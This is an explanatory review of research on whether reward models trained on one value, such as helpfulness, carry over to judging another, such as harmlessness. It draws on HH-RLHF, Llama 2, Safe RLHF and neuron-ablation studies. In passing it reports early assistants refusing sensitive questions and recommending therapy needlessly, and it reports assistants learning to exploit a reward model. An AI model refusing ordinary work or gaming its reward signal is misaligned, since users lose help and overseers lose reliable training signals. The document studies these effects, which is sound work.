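# Whether learned judgments about one value carry over to judging another

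## What it means for a learned judgment to carry over

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to requests. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or another AI system, pick the better of two responses to the same request by some standard, called a value, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty or fairness. They then use the scores to train AI assistants, which receive many requests where a value other than the one the reward model was trained on is at stake. Transfer is the part of the reward model's performance on this second value that comes from training on the first. Psychologists have a similar dispute about whether moral judgment in people is one capacity or several.

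A single pair of responses shows the difficulty. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained one reward model only on helpfulness comparisons and another only on harmlessness comparisons. They then gave both models the same email request with two responses, one that supplied the information and one that refused on what amounts to privacy grounds. The helpfulness model scored the informative response higher, while the harmlessness model scored the refusal higher.

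Human labels show the same split. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces a pair from HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which the response marked worse refuses to give out Senator Warren's home address. The label is correct by the standard behind it, helpfulness, because the refusal is less helpful, though the paper treats it as label noise. Someone choosing the less harmful response would presumably have picked the refusal.

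### How a reward model learns a score

Each training example has three parts: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Take a language model, attach a small linear layer to its internal state at the end of the text, and let that layer output one number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

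P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The loss for that example is −log P, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the dataset.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so P is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the chosen score up relative to the rejected one much more strongly. At a difference of 3, P is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so training on the pair changes the scores little.

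Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that researchers should check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not read the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A reward model is well calibrated if, when the formula gives a response 73%, people pick that response about 73% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

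The label records only which of two responses was preferred, and the loss doesn't specify the value being judged, so the model learns whatever features of the text predict the preference. For helpfulness labels, these might be thoroughness, willingness to comply, a confident tone, or all three. Whether the judgment carries over to a second value depends on whether the same features also predict the labels for that value, and in which direction.

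Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is where the scores get used. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, and finally have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and update it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The language model under training is the assistant model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

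total reward = r − λ × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's distribution of responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that change. Bai and colleagues used λ = 0.001, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. RLHF is now one of several stages in training an assistant, along with supervised training on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

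### The cross-value accuracy test

The basic test of transfer is simple. Train a reward model on pairs with labels for value A. Take fresh pairs with labels for value B. Score both responses in each pair and count how often the higher score goes to the response that the B label favours. With two responses per pair, guessing gets 50%. (Some newer benchmarks ask the model to pick the best of several responses, and there the chance level is lower: 25% with four.)

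The result can land above chance, at chance or below it. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models managed all three on different sets of helpfulness pairs, averaged over the models they trained:

| Helpfulness test set | Number of pairs | Harmlessness-only model | Helpfulness-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 74.25% | 23.47% |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 49.40% | 63.96% |
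| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | 15.85% | 95.61% |

AlpacaEval Hard compares the outputs of two assistants on ordinary instructions. LLMBar Neighbor is an adversarial set whose builders used similar prompts to produce tougher comparisons, and it penalises answers that are only superficially helpful. MT-Bench Hard has so few pairs that a score between about 40% and 60% would be hard to tell from guessing.

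Tanwar and Atanasova take the LLMBar result as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. The numbers fit about as well with a more mundane explanation, that the training mostly taught the model to mark down eager-looking responses. This would help on a test where the eager-looking response is usually the wrong one and hurt accuracy badly on ordinary instructions, which would explain why the two columns are nearly mirror images. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

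A score of 15.85% is very different from 50%, although both count as failures. A reward model at 15.85% holds a lot of information about which response is more helpful, and reversing all its choices would make it right 84% of the time. Reversing a model that scores 50% because its scores are unrelated to the labels would not improve it. The difference matters even more once RLHF begins. An unrelated signal gives the assistant no consistent push on value B, so its behaviour there depends on other things. A reversed signal pushes the assistant towards the worse response by B's standard throughout training. When Anthropic researchers ran the test in 2022 with helpfulness and harmlessness, they found below-chance transfer in both directions.

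Flipping the sign is of limited use as a fix, because finding out that the sign is wrong requires some B labels, and anyone with enough of them to do so could train on them.

The lower reference point for accuracy is chance, and the upper one is well below 100% because people often disagree about these comparisons. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, but only 61.65% when a single label had to cover both. Tanwar and Atanasova's single-value models scored between 69% and 75% on held-out pairs for the value they were trained on. A cross-value accuracy of 65% on similar data would therefore be close to the best achievable. Label noise can also hide reversal by moving measured accuracy toward 50%. If a quarter of B labels are wrong at random, a reward model that truly agrees with B on 20% of pairs will score 35%,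 and one that truly agrees on 67% will score 58%.

### A toy example

A small calculation shows how much the relation between two values determines the test's result. Suppose two reward models, one for A and one for B, score the same large collection of response pairs. Each model's score difference for a pair is its score for the first response minus its score for the second. The models agree on the pair if their differences have the same sign. Both differences average zero because the order of the responses is arbitrary. Suppose also that they are jointly normal (the two-variable bell curve) with correlation r.

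Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the chance that both differences are negative as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a result known to the mathematician Stieltjes in 1889. By symmetry the chance that both are positive is the same. Adding the two gives

share of pairs on which the models agree = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At a correlation of r = 0.5, the models agree on 67% of pairs, compared with 50% at r = 0 and about 20% at r = −0.8. A correlation of 0.5, which most social scientists would consider strong, therefore raises agreement only 17 points above chance. Even at r = 0.9, the models agree on only 86% of pairs.

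Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are positively correlated on everyday questions (r = 0.5) but negatively correlated on risky requests (r = −0.8). Using the same two reward models, a researcher who samples only everyday questions will measure 67% and report positive transfer, while one who samples only risky requests will measure 20% and report a reversal. A third, whose test set is 64% everyday and 36% risky, will measure almost exactly 50% and may well conclude that the two values are unrelated. This is probably the worst mistake of the three, because the values are related in both parts of the test set and the opposite effects cancel out in the average.

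So measured transfer depends on which pairs are in the sample as well as on how the values are related. Real data show the same pattern, though less cleanly. On two sets of pairs that both test harmlessness, Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models picked the right response 0.22% of the time when the request was dangerous and should have been refused, and 91.36% of the time when the request merely sounded alarming and deserved an answer. Choices between answering and refusing are also unlikely to produce a neat bell curve, so the formula is better for building intuition than for predicting specific numbers.

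The sampling problem is worse when the prompts change along with the value. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers gathered helpfulness comparisons by asking for help with ordinary tasks, and harmlessness comparisons by trying to provoke harmful responses. Training a reward model on one set and testing it on the other therefore changes both the value and the kind of conversation. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) avoids this problem by labeling the same pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a difference in prompts cannot explain any disagreement between the labels.

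In that dataset, the safer of two responses may still be unsafe. The *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* paper ran an AI safety filter over 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the filter flagged 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. Only 8% of those HH-RLHF pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. A reward model could do well on the other 92% without learning what separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

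### Three kinds of transfer

The cross-value test measures transfer to a new value, but imperfectly, because labels for one value often reflect another as well. Bai and colleagues told their helpfulness workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response. If a reward model trained on those labels does well on honesty, that is partly because of the instructions. On a separate test set, however, their reward model's most confident errors were about honesty. In its three worst errors, it scored a polished but misleading answer above a plain admission of ignorance.

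A reward model can also apply the same value in a new subject area. Bai and colleagues scored conversations from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a dataset of exchanges between people and a different AI system, and the utterances that its annotators had marked harmful got significantly lower scores. This is evidence that a learned judgment about harm carries over to new material, but not that it carries over to another value, such as fairness. The two kinds of carryover are easy to confuse when a study changes the material and the value at once, or when it reports success on "unseen" tests without saying what was new about them.

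A learned judgment may also fail to carry over when a reward model is used to train an assistant. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs shows how the reward model ranks existing responses, but RLHF trains the assistant to produce new responses that score as high as possible, and those may resemble nothing in the test set. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained assistants against one while tracking their scores on the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model that wasn't used to train the assistants gave lower scores, because the assistants had learned to produce responses that the other reward model in particular scored highly.

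Some experiments involve more than one of these steps. Bai and colleagues also ran RLHF on models that already knew Python, using comparisons with almost no code in them, and then tested the assistants on programming problems. The larger ones improved a little and the smaller ones got worse. The test covers a new subject area, but it measures the assistants, so it leaves open how well the reward model could have judged code. Prompting the largest model with a few examples did slightly better than RLHF, so the larger models' gain may reflect a general improvement in following instructions.

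An assistant can score well and still behave badly, even when the value being judged stays the same. At an early stage of the Anthropic project, many assistants answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the top tail of those in the comparison data. Bai and colleagues explain that replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful request is probably enough to score very well, and is much easier to learn than being helpful.

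## Helpfulness and harmlessness: reward models tested on each other's data

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of transfer between two values in 2022, using comparisons they released as HH-RLHF. Many later experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness use the same data, so their results depend heavily on what the team asked its crowdworkers to do.

### How the two halves of HH-RLHF came about

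The workers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. When they were asking for help, they picked the better reply, and when they were trying to provoke harm, they picked the *more harmful* one. The conversation continued from the reply they picked, even though the more harmful reply became the rejected one in the training pair. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to get better as they went on, and harmlessness conversations worse.

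Bai and colleagues set it up this way so that workers could fully trick the models, and they advised others training harmless models to do the opposite. Beyond the opening turn, the reward models' training data had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests, only labels for which of two replies was less bad. The workers also had no definition of harm to follow. The core collection had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, but later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

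In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 replies labeled as the harmless choice. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to respond properly, instead printing a string of symbols, repeating the question or saying it didn't understand.

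This probably explains much of what follows. Training on these pairs pushes a reward model to score a useless reply above one that engages with the request, but on helpfulness pairs a useless reply should nearly always lose. HH-RLHF therefore sets the two values against each other, and some of that opposition comes from the failures of early models rather than from any deep conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm.

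The two halves also cover mostly different topics. Chehbouni and colleagues ran an automatic topic analysis on each half and found only one shared topic, which consisted of generic words people use when talking to an assistant. The helpfulness conversations were about cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness conversations were about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

### Mixing the data in steps of 10%

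Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of data that ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data couldn't explain differences in results between mixtures. They tested each model on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below chance on the other value. Adding some of the other value's data fixed this, and the exact proportion mattered more for small models than for large ones. In small models, accuracy changed gradually with the mixture, and the average over both values had a distinct peak somewhere in the middle. In large models, a small share of the other value's data produced most of the improvement, and accuracy was nearly flat across the mixtures in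 between.

Changing the weights in the loss gave a similar picture. Because they had more helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues tried

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the RLHF penalty.) Raising λ from 1 to 10 cost the smallest model 7.4% of accuracy on helpfulness and the largest 1.5%. Average accuracy over the two values was better at 2 or 3 than at 1.

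Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model may cope so well with two conflicting standards because it in effect classifies the conversation first, then scores the reply by whichever standard fits. Another of their experiments makes this plausible by showing that the two kinds of conversation are easy to tell apart using a language model's internal activations. They recorded these activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how far a new prompt's activations lay from them. Without any harmful examples, this distance ranked a random red-teaming prompt above a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, and ten harmful examples raised this to 94%.

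The conflict is also unusual among preference datasets. When Bai and colleagues mixed HH-RLHF with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each as models trained on it alone. Leaving something out of training therefore doesn't always push transfer far below chance.

An independent attempt got a milder result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) trained reward models on the public HH-RLHF data, and the harmlessness-only one picked the more helpful reply 49.5% of the time. That is chance, while Anthropic had found accuracy far below it. The paper also used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, and scored a safe reply to each against a harmful one:

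| Training data | Scores the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

It is unclear why the two experiments disagree about harmlessness training. Anthropic's reward models had an extra stage of training on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and the test pairs may also have differed. If fewer of the 2023 pairs set a real answer against a non-answer, a model that had learned to favour non-answers would have had fewer chances to be wrong. This explanation is a guess and may not account for the whole gap.

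The row for both values has a clearer explanation. The label doesn't record which standard the worker used, so training on the pooled data can only fit an average over standards. The paper proves that the fitted score ranks replies by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over the unrecorded standards. A harmful but extremely helpful reply would beat many alternatives, so it can outscore a refusal that would beat few.

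### Meta's two reward models

Meta drew the practical conclusion in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of open chat models. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, on the grounds that a single model would have to learn both which reply is better and which prompts are adversarial. The paper reports each model's accuracy on the other's test set, along with results for SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model trained to judge helpfulness:

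| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% | 43.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% | 34.2% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% | 66.8% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety models were each trained on some of the other's data, which may explain why neither scores below chance on the other's task. The helpfulness model is within four points of the safety model on both safety sets, and the safety model scores just above 50% on helpfulness. About half of the helpfulness model's training data came from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets, and 10% of the safety model's training data was about helpfulness. Going by Anthropic's curves, even that 10% is enough to keep a large model from scoring below chance. SteamSHP-XL is a cleaner test of training on helpfulness,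 and it scores well below chance on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs.

What Meta's safety labels measure also matters. In 47% of the safety pairs both replies were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe, which leaves 18% in which a safe reply beat an unsafe one. When both replies are safe, something other than safety has to decide most of the labels, and helpfulness is the obvious candidate. Meta found that the added helpfulness data was especially useful on exactly these pairs. Part of the helpfulness model's good showing on "safety" is therefore helpfulness under another name. (Accuracy also varies a lot between kinds of harm, which a single safety figure hides.)

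The paper illustrates the conflict with two selected replies on which the models disagree. One explains how a Ponzi scheme works and how its organisers set it up, then warns that such schemes are illegal. It scored 0.98 on helpfulness and 0.21 on safety. The other refuses to help someone sell cars that don't run, and scored 0.20 on helpfulness and 0.95 on safety. The Ponzi answer contains only what an encyclopedia would, so its low safety score seems to reflect the topic as much as the content.

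Developers continued to train separate reward models after Llama 2. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs and a separate safety model that classifies single replies as safe or unsafe. Judging replies one at a time avoids the problem with HH-RLHF, where the less harmful of two bad replies is treated as the good example. Developers still have to combine the two scores into one reward, which creates other problems.

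### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the fullest cross-value test. They trained six pretrained language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, separately on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both. Using three random seeds per combination gave them 54 reward models, which they scored on three public benchmarks whose questions did not come from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

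A reward model has to pick the better of two replies in RewardBench and the best of several, usually four, in RewardBench 2. XSTest, which is part of RewardBench, contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that only sound alarming. Meta's example of the second type is a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". The figures below are averages over the models of each kind.

| Test | Chance | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
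|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 50% | 95.78% | 0.22% | 41.56% |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 50% | 99.00% | 18.67% | 87.00% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 50% | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| XSTest, should answer | 50% | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 25% | 69.68% | 11.09% | 33.41% |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 50% | 17.83% | 87.39% | 88.44% |
| LLMBar Natural | 50% | 44.44% | 61.39% | 57.17% |
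| Factuality | 25% | 32.53% | 27.65% | 27.18% |
| Precise instruction following | 25% | 26.28% | 23.30% | 22.64% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 25% | 37.34% | 20.64% | 18.84% |

The 0.22% comes from 18 helpfulness-only models judging 100 dangerous requests each. Out of 1,800 choices, they preferred the refusal about four times.

The two XSTest rows are the most informative because they show what each kind of training taught. Subtracting a model's "should answer" score from 100% gives the share of harmless prompts on which it preferred the refusal. The harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal on 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.24% of the harmless ones, while the helpfulness-only models preferred it on 11.51% and 8.64%. Neither kind distinguished much between a dangerous request and one that only sounds dangerous. They had learned something closer to "prefer refusals" and "prefer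 answers", which disagree whenever a pair contains one refusal and one answer.

Only the models trained on both halves treated harmful and harmless prompts very differently, preferring the refusal on 86.08% of the harmful ones and 36.09% of the harmless ones. Although these results are far from good, they suggest that the models learned when to refuse from training on both values together, which fits Anthropic's idea of classifying first and scoring second.

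Tanwar and Atanasova count "should answer" prompts as harmlessness tests, which also affects how to read the harmlessness scores. The choice is reasonable, since a good judge of harm has to recognise its absence. By that standard, the harmlessness-only models fail badly at half of the value they were trained to judge, while the helpfulness-only models succeed at that half.

### What the mixed models lost

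Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two values interfere with each other, since the mixed models often do worse than the specialists. To measure the loss they define *behavioural retention*. Take all the test items that at least one of the two single-value models gets right, and ask what share of them the mixed model also gets right:

retention = (items right for the mixed model and for at least one specialist) / (items right for at least one specialist)

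The average was 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It reached 0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard but fell to 0.24 on LLMBar Neighbor, the adversarial set on which harmlessness-only models had done well. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this to mean that broad behaviours, such as general helpfulness and simple refusals, persist through joint training, while subtler ones don't.

Retention is a flawed measure when the specialists are near-opposites, because it is then essentially the same as the mixed model's accuracy. On dangerous requests, the harmlessness-only models are right 95.78% of the time and the helpfulness-only models almost never, so at least one of them is right on about 96% of the items. The mixed models are right on 41.56%. Dividing 41.56% by 96% gives 0.43, and the reported retention is 0.4255. A mixed model also can't agree with both specialists when they disagree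 on nearly every pair, so low retention on LLMBar mainly means that it agreed with the helpfulness model.

The imbalance in HH-RLHF may explain much of the mixed models' loss. About 73% of the dataset is helpfulness data, by Chehbouni and colleagues' count. On the helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.5%, against about 51.3% for the helpfulness-only models. On the harmlessness tests, they averaged 61.0%, against about 70.8% for the harmlessness-only models. Nearly all the loss was therefore on harmlessness, the value with less data. Anthropic had held the total number of comparisons fixed while varying the shares, and found that extra weight on harmlessness improved the average.

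Larger models also lost less from joint training, at least in the SmolLM2 family. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, joint training lowered accuracy relative to the average of the two specialists by about 6 points for the smallest SmolLM2, 4 for the middle one, and about 1 for the largest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. On the public benchmarks, the largest jointly trained SmolLM2 averaged 72.1% on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness, both within a point of the matching specialist. GPT-2 showed no such trend, and its largest version lost about 6 points. The SmolLM2 results therefore agree with Anthropic's finding about scale better than the paper's overall conclusion suggests.

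Even when the mixed models chose correctly, they scored the two replies closer together than the specialists did. An assistant trained against the mixed models would get a weaker signal favoring the better reply.

### The exception: LLMBar

On the four adversarial LLMBar sets, reward models trained only on harmlessness data picked the more helpful reply 64% to 74% of the time, while those trained only on helpfulness data did so 21% to 41% of the time, the reverse of the usual order. Some of the wrong replies answer a similar but different instruction, and others are deliberately unhelpful replies written by GPT-4.

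This result is positive transfer from harmlessness to a demanding kind of helpfulness if Tanwar and Atanasova are right to call it robustness, but it is a coincidence if the models simply give lower scores to eager replies everywhere.

Several of the paper's results favour the second account. The harmlessness-only models drop to 44.44% on LLMBar Natural, which has no adversarial construction, and to 17.83% on AlpacaEval Easy. A model that had learned to spot bad answers shouldn't do so much worse when the bad answers are no longer disguised. On precise instruction following, where careful reading should help, they score 26.28%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

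The differences between model families also fit poorly with the robustness interpretation. On the LLMBar set built from GPT-4's instructions, GPT-2 models trained only on harmlessness data scored 70% to 76%, while the newer SmolLM2 models scored 54% to 58%. On a set that compares correct human solutions to math problems with wrong machine-written ones, the GPT-2 models scored 64% to 76% and the SmolLM2 models 19% to 32%. Harmlessness data can't have taught either family much mathematics, and a model that can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones should score near 50%. Scores this far above and below 50% suggest that the models were responding to some surface difference, such as length or style, which the two families scored in opposite ways.

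Harmlessness-only models score clearly above chance on the Focus set, at 37.34% against 25%, and somewhat above chance on factuality, which supports Tanwar and Atanasova. A tendency to score eager replies lower could also produce these results, but the paper doesn't show that it did. Testing the models on pairs in which the correct reply is long and enthusiastic and the wrong one is short and hesitant would settle the matter. The harmlessness-only models would stay above chance if they were really robust, but fall below it again if they were simply scoring eager replies lower.

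### Inside the reward models

Below-chance transfer could arise because the two kinds of training build separate mechanisms that happen to give opposite answers, or because they use the same mechanism with the sign reversed. Tanwar and Atanasova tried to determine which by looking at individual neurons, the units in each layer of a network whose activation varies with the input.

To choose which neurons to study in each reward model, they first averaged every neuron's activation over text from that model's own kind of data and kept the 10% with the highest averages. They then measured the overlap between two models' selections by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was about 50% for the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer.

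The random baseline is as high as 30% because the selected neurons sit mostly in the late layers, and random draws that match this distribution across layers overlap more often. Two tenths of a network drawn without regard to layer would normally overlap by only about 5%. The baseline doesn't account for the fact that both reward models were trained from the same pretrained language model. A neuron that was very active before any reward training probably stayed active after either kind, so an overlap of 50% could partly reflect this common starting point.

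Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated the chosen neurons, setting them to zero, and tested the models again. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness-only model lowered its score on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised its score on helpfulness tests. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness-only model lowered its helpfulness score by 7 points and raised its harmlessness score by about 5. They infer that neurons serving one value actively interfere with the other.

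The gains may simply reflect damage to the reward models. A badly damaged reward model drifts towards guessing, which raises its score on any test where it had been below chance. After ablation, the helpfulness-only version of the largest SmolLM2 fell from about 75% to 50% on HH-RLHF pairs, which is chance level. The averages also combine very uneven effects. Ablation hardly changed the harmlessness-only GPT-2 large, but it lowered the largest SmolLM2's score on harmlessness tests by 24 points.

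The ablations of the mixed models are more telling. Tanwar and Atanasova split the neurons into those that both specialists had used and those that only one had, and removed each group in turn from the mixed model:

| Neurons removed | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.00 | −4.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.18 | −0.76 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.00 | −0.83 |

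So the mixed models depend heavily on the shared neurons and hardly at all on the rest. With an overlap of 50%, the shared group should be about twice as large as either of the others, but in most cases its effect is more than twice as large.

The last step was patching, which meant running the same text through a specialist and the mixed model, copying the specialist's activations into the mixed model at the shared neurons, and checking whether accuracy on a test went up or down. This was done once with the helpfulness-only model as the specialist and once with the harmlessness-only model. The score is +1 if the two patches change accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they change it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither has an effect. Neurons that carry information useful for both values should give positive scores.

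On harmlessness tests, patches at the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while patches at randomly chosen neurons and at unshared neurons both averaged +0.375. The two specialists therefore pushed the mixed model in opposite directions at the neurons they shared. This is the paper's best evidence that the specialists use the same mechanism with the sign reversed, and it agrees with the XSTest results, in which one model prefers the refusal and the other prefers the answer on nearly every prompt.

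The effect almost disappears on helpfulness tests. The shared neurons averaged −0.039, compared with +0.088 for random ones, and results on individual tests ranged from −0.67 on AlpacaEval Hard to +1.00 on math. The method also counts only the direction of a change, not its size. The neuron evidence for a conflict is decent for refusals but weak elsewhere.

### Other data and larger models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained on one dataset, and its flaws could be producing much of the reversal. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, give some reason to think that the way Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons isn't the cause. They trained reward models with 1.4 billion parameters on five preference datasets and compared their scores on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Training on harmlessness data shifted the scores in one direction,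 while training on any of the other four datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness data, summaries, web-based question answering and conversations written by volunteers) shifted them in another.

The harmlessness result is more doubtful, because SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs but 43.8%, much closer to chance, on Meta's safety pairs. Meta's pairs came from better models and more detailed guidelines, and only a minority paired a safe reply with an unsafe one. How far the model scores below chance evidently depends on how often the pairs require choosing between answering and not answering.

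All 54 models are tiny by current standards. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model handled mixed data well, but Bai and colleagues report no size at which models trained on only one value stopped scoring below chance on the other. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models also showed the reversal at every size, preferring the right refusal on 8% to 15% of XSTest's harmful prompts, with no trend from smallest to largest.

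*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tested deliberately reversed labels on larger models. It trained reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with 1,000 pairs from a single subject in which the harmful reply was labeled as better. The model trained on medical advice preferred the harmful reply in 97% of legal pairs, 95% of sports pairs and 83% of financial pairs, but only 55% of relationship pairs. The model trained on financial advice preferred it in at least 90% of pairs in every subject tested. A reversed judgment can thus spread widely from little data in a model several times larger than Tanwar and Atanasova's. Because the labels were reversed from the start, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary helpfulness data would produce a reversal in a model of that size.

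## Training one assistant on several values at once

Developers want an assistant that is both helpful and harmless, so they seldom rely on training for one value to improve the other. In multi-objective RLHF, they train a single assistant on reward signals for several values. These experiments measure how much improving an assistant on one value worsens it on another. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because an assistant that improves on both values was trained on both. The most useful results on transfer come from runs where researchers put all the weight on one value and still measure the other.

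### Pareto fronts

Suppose a developer trains the same starting model in three ways and scores the results out of 10:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 |
| Helpfulness only | 9 | 2 |
| Both, equal weights | 7 | 7 |
| Harmlessness only | 3 | 9 |

An assistant is on the Pareto front if no other available assistant does better on one value without doing worse on another. The three trained assistants are on the front, but the starting model isn't, because the equal-weights assistant beats it on both values.

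This front is wide. The helpfulness-only assistant scores 2 on harmlessness, 7 points below the best available. If optimising helpfulness also delivered harmlessness, that assistant would score about 9 on both, and the front would shrink to a point. The front alone also doesn't show that helpfulness training made the assistant less harmless, lowering its score from 4 to 2.

A narrow front doesn't prove that training on one value helps with the other. If the values were unrelated, helpfulness training might give (9, 4), harmlessness training (4, 9), and training on both (9, 9). The front would then be a single point, even though training on either value alone hadn't helped with the other.

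Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a case much like this. They scored the same responses with two reward models at a time and counted how often both models ranked a pair of responses the same way. Helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on 26% of pairs, humor and helpfulness models on 36% to 38%, and models of summary quality and faithfulness on 44%. The arcsine formula from the toy example, applied to their rank correlations after the usual conversion, comes within a percentage point of each figure. For one pair of summary models, the front almost disappeared. A single assistant gave nearly identical responses whatever weights it was told to follow, and even assistants trained separately for each weighting spread out only slightly along the front.

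### Weighted sums and constraints

The simplest way to combine two signals is to add them:

R = w × r_help + (1 − w) × r_harm

Each weighting w needs its own training run. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU-hours for eleven weightings on BeaverTails, a public dataset of mostly harmful questions.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. In the table above, the balanced assistant has the highest total for any w between about 0.33 and 0.71. If it had scored 5.5 on both values, then for every w, one specialist or the other would have had a higher total. It would still have been on the front, because neither specialist would have beaten it on both values.

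*Safe RLHF* treats harmlessness as a limit to stay within. Its reward model R judges helpfulness in the usual way. Its cost model C learns from comparisons of which response is more harmful, and also from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that a cost above zero means unsafe. The goal is then to

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d sets the safety margin. To enforce the limit, training adds a penalty with an adjustable multiplier m:

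loss = −average R + m × (average C + d)

The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Three rounds of this training, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, cut the share of harmful responses on the test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared responses head to head, and the resulting Elo ratings put the final assistant 364 points above Alpaca on helpfulness and 238 points above it on harmlessness.

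The paper also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. The very high and very low penalties made the assistant better on one value but worse on the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable penalty.

Alpaca started well inside the front, like the untrained model in the table, so it had room to improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Each round also added new comparisons for each value, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to make the assistant fail. The gains on both values are therefore not evidence that the two support each other.

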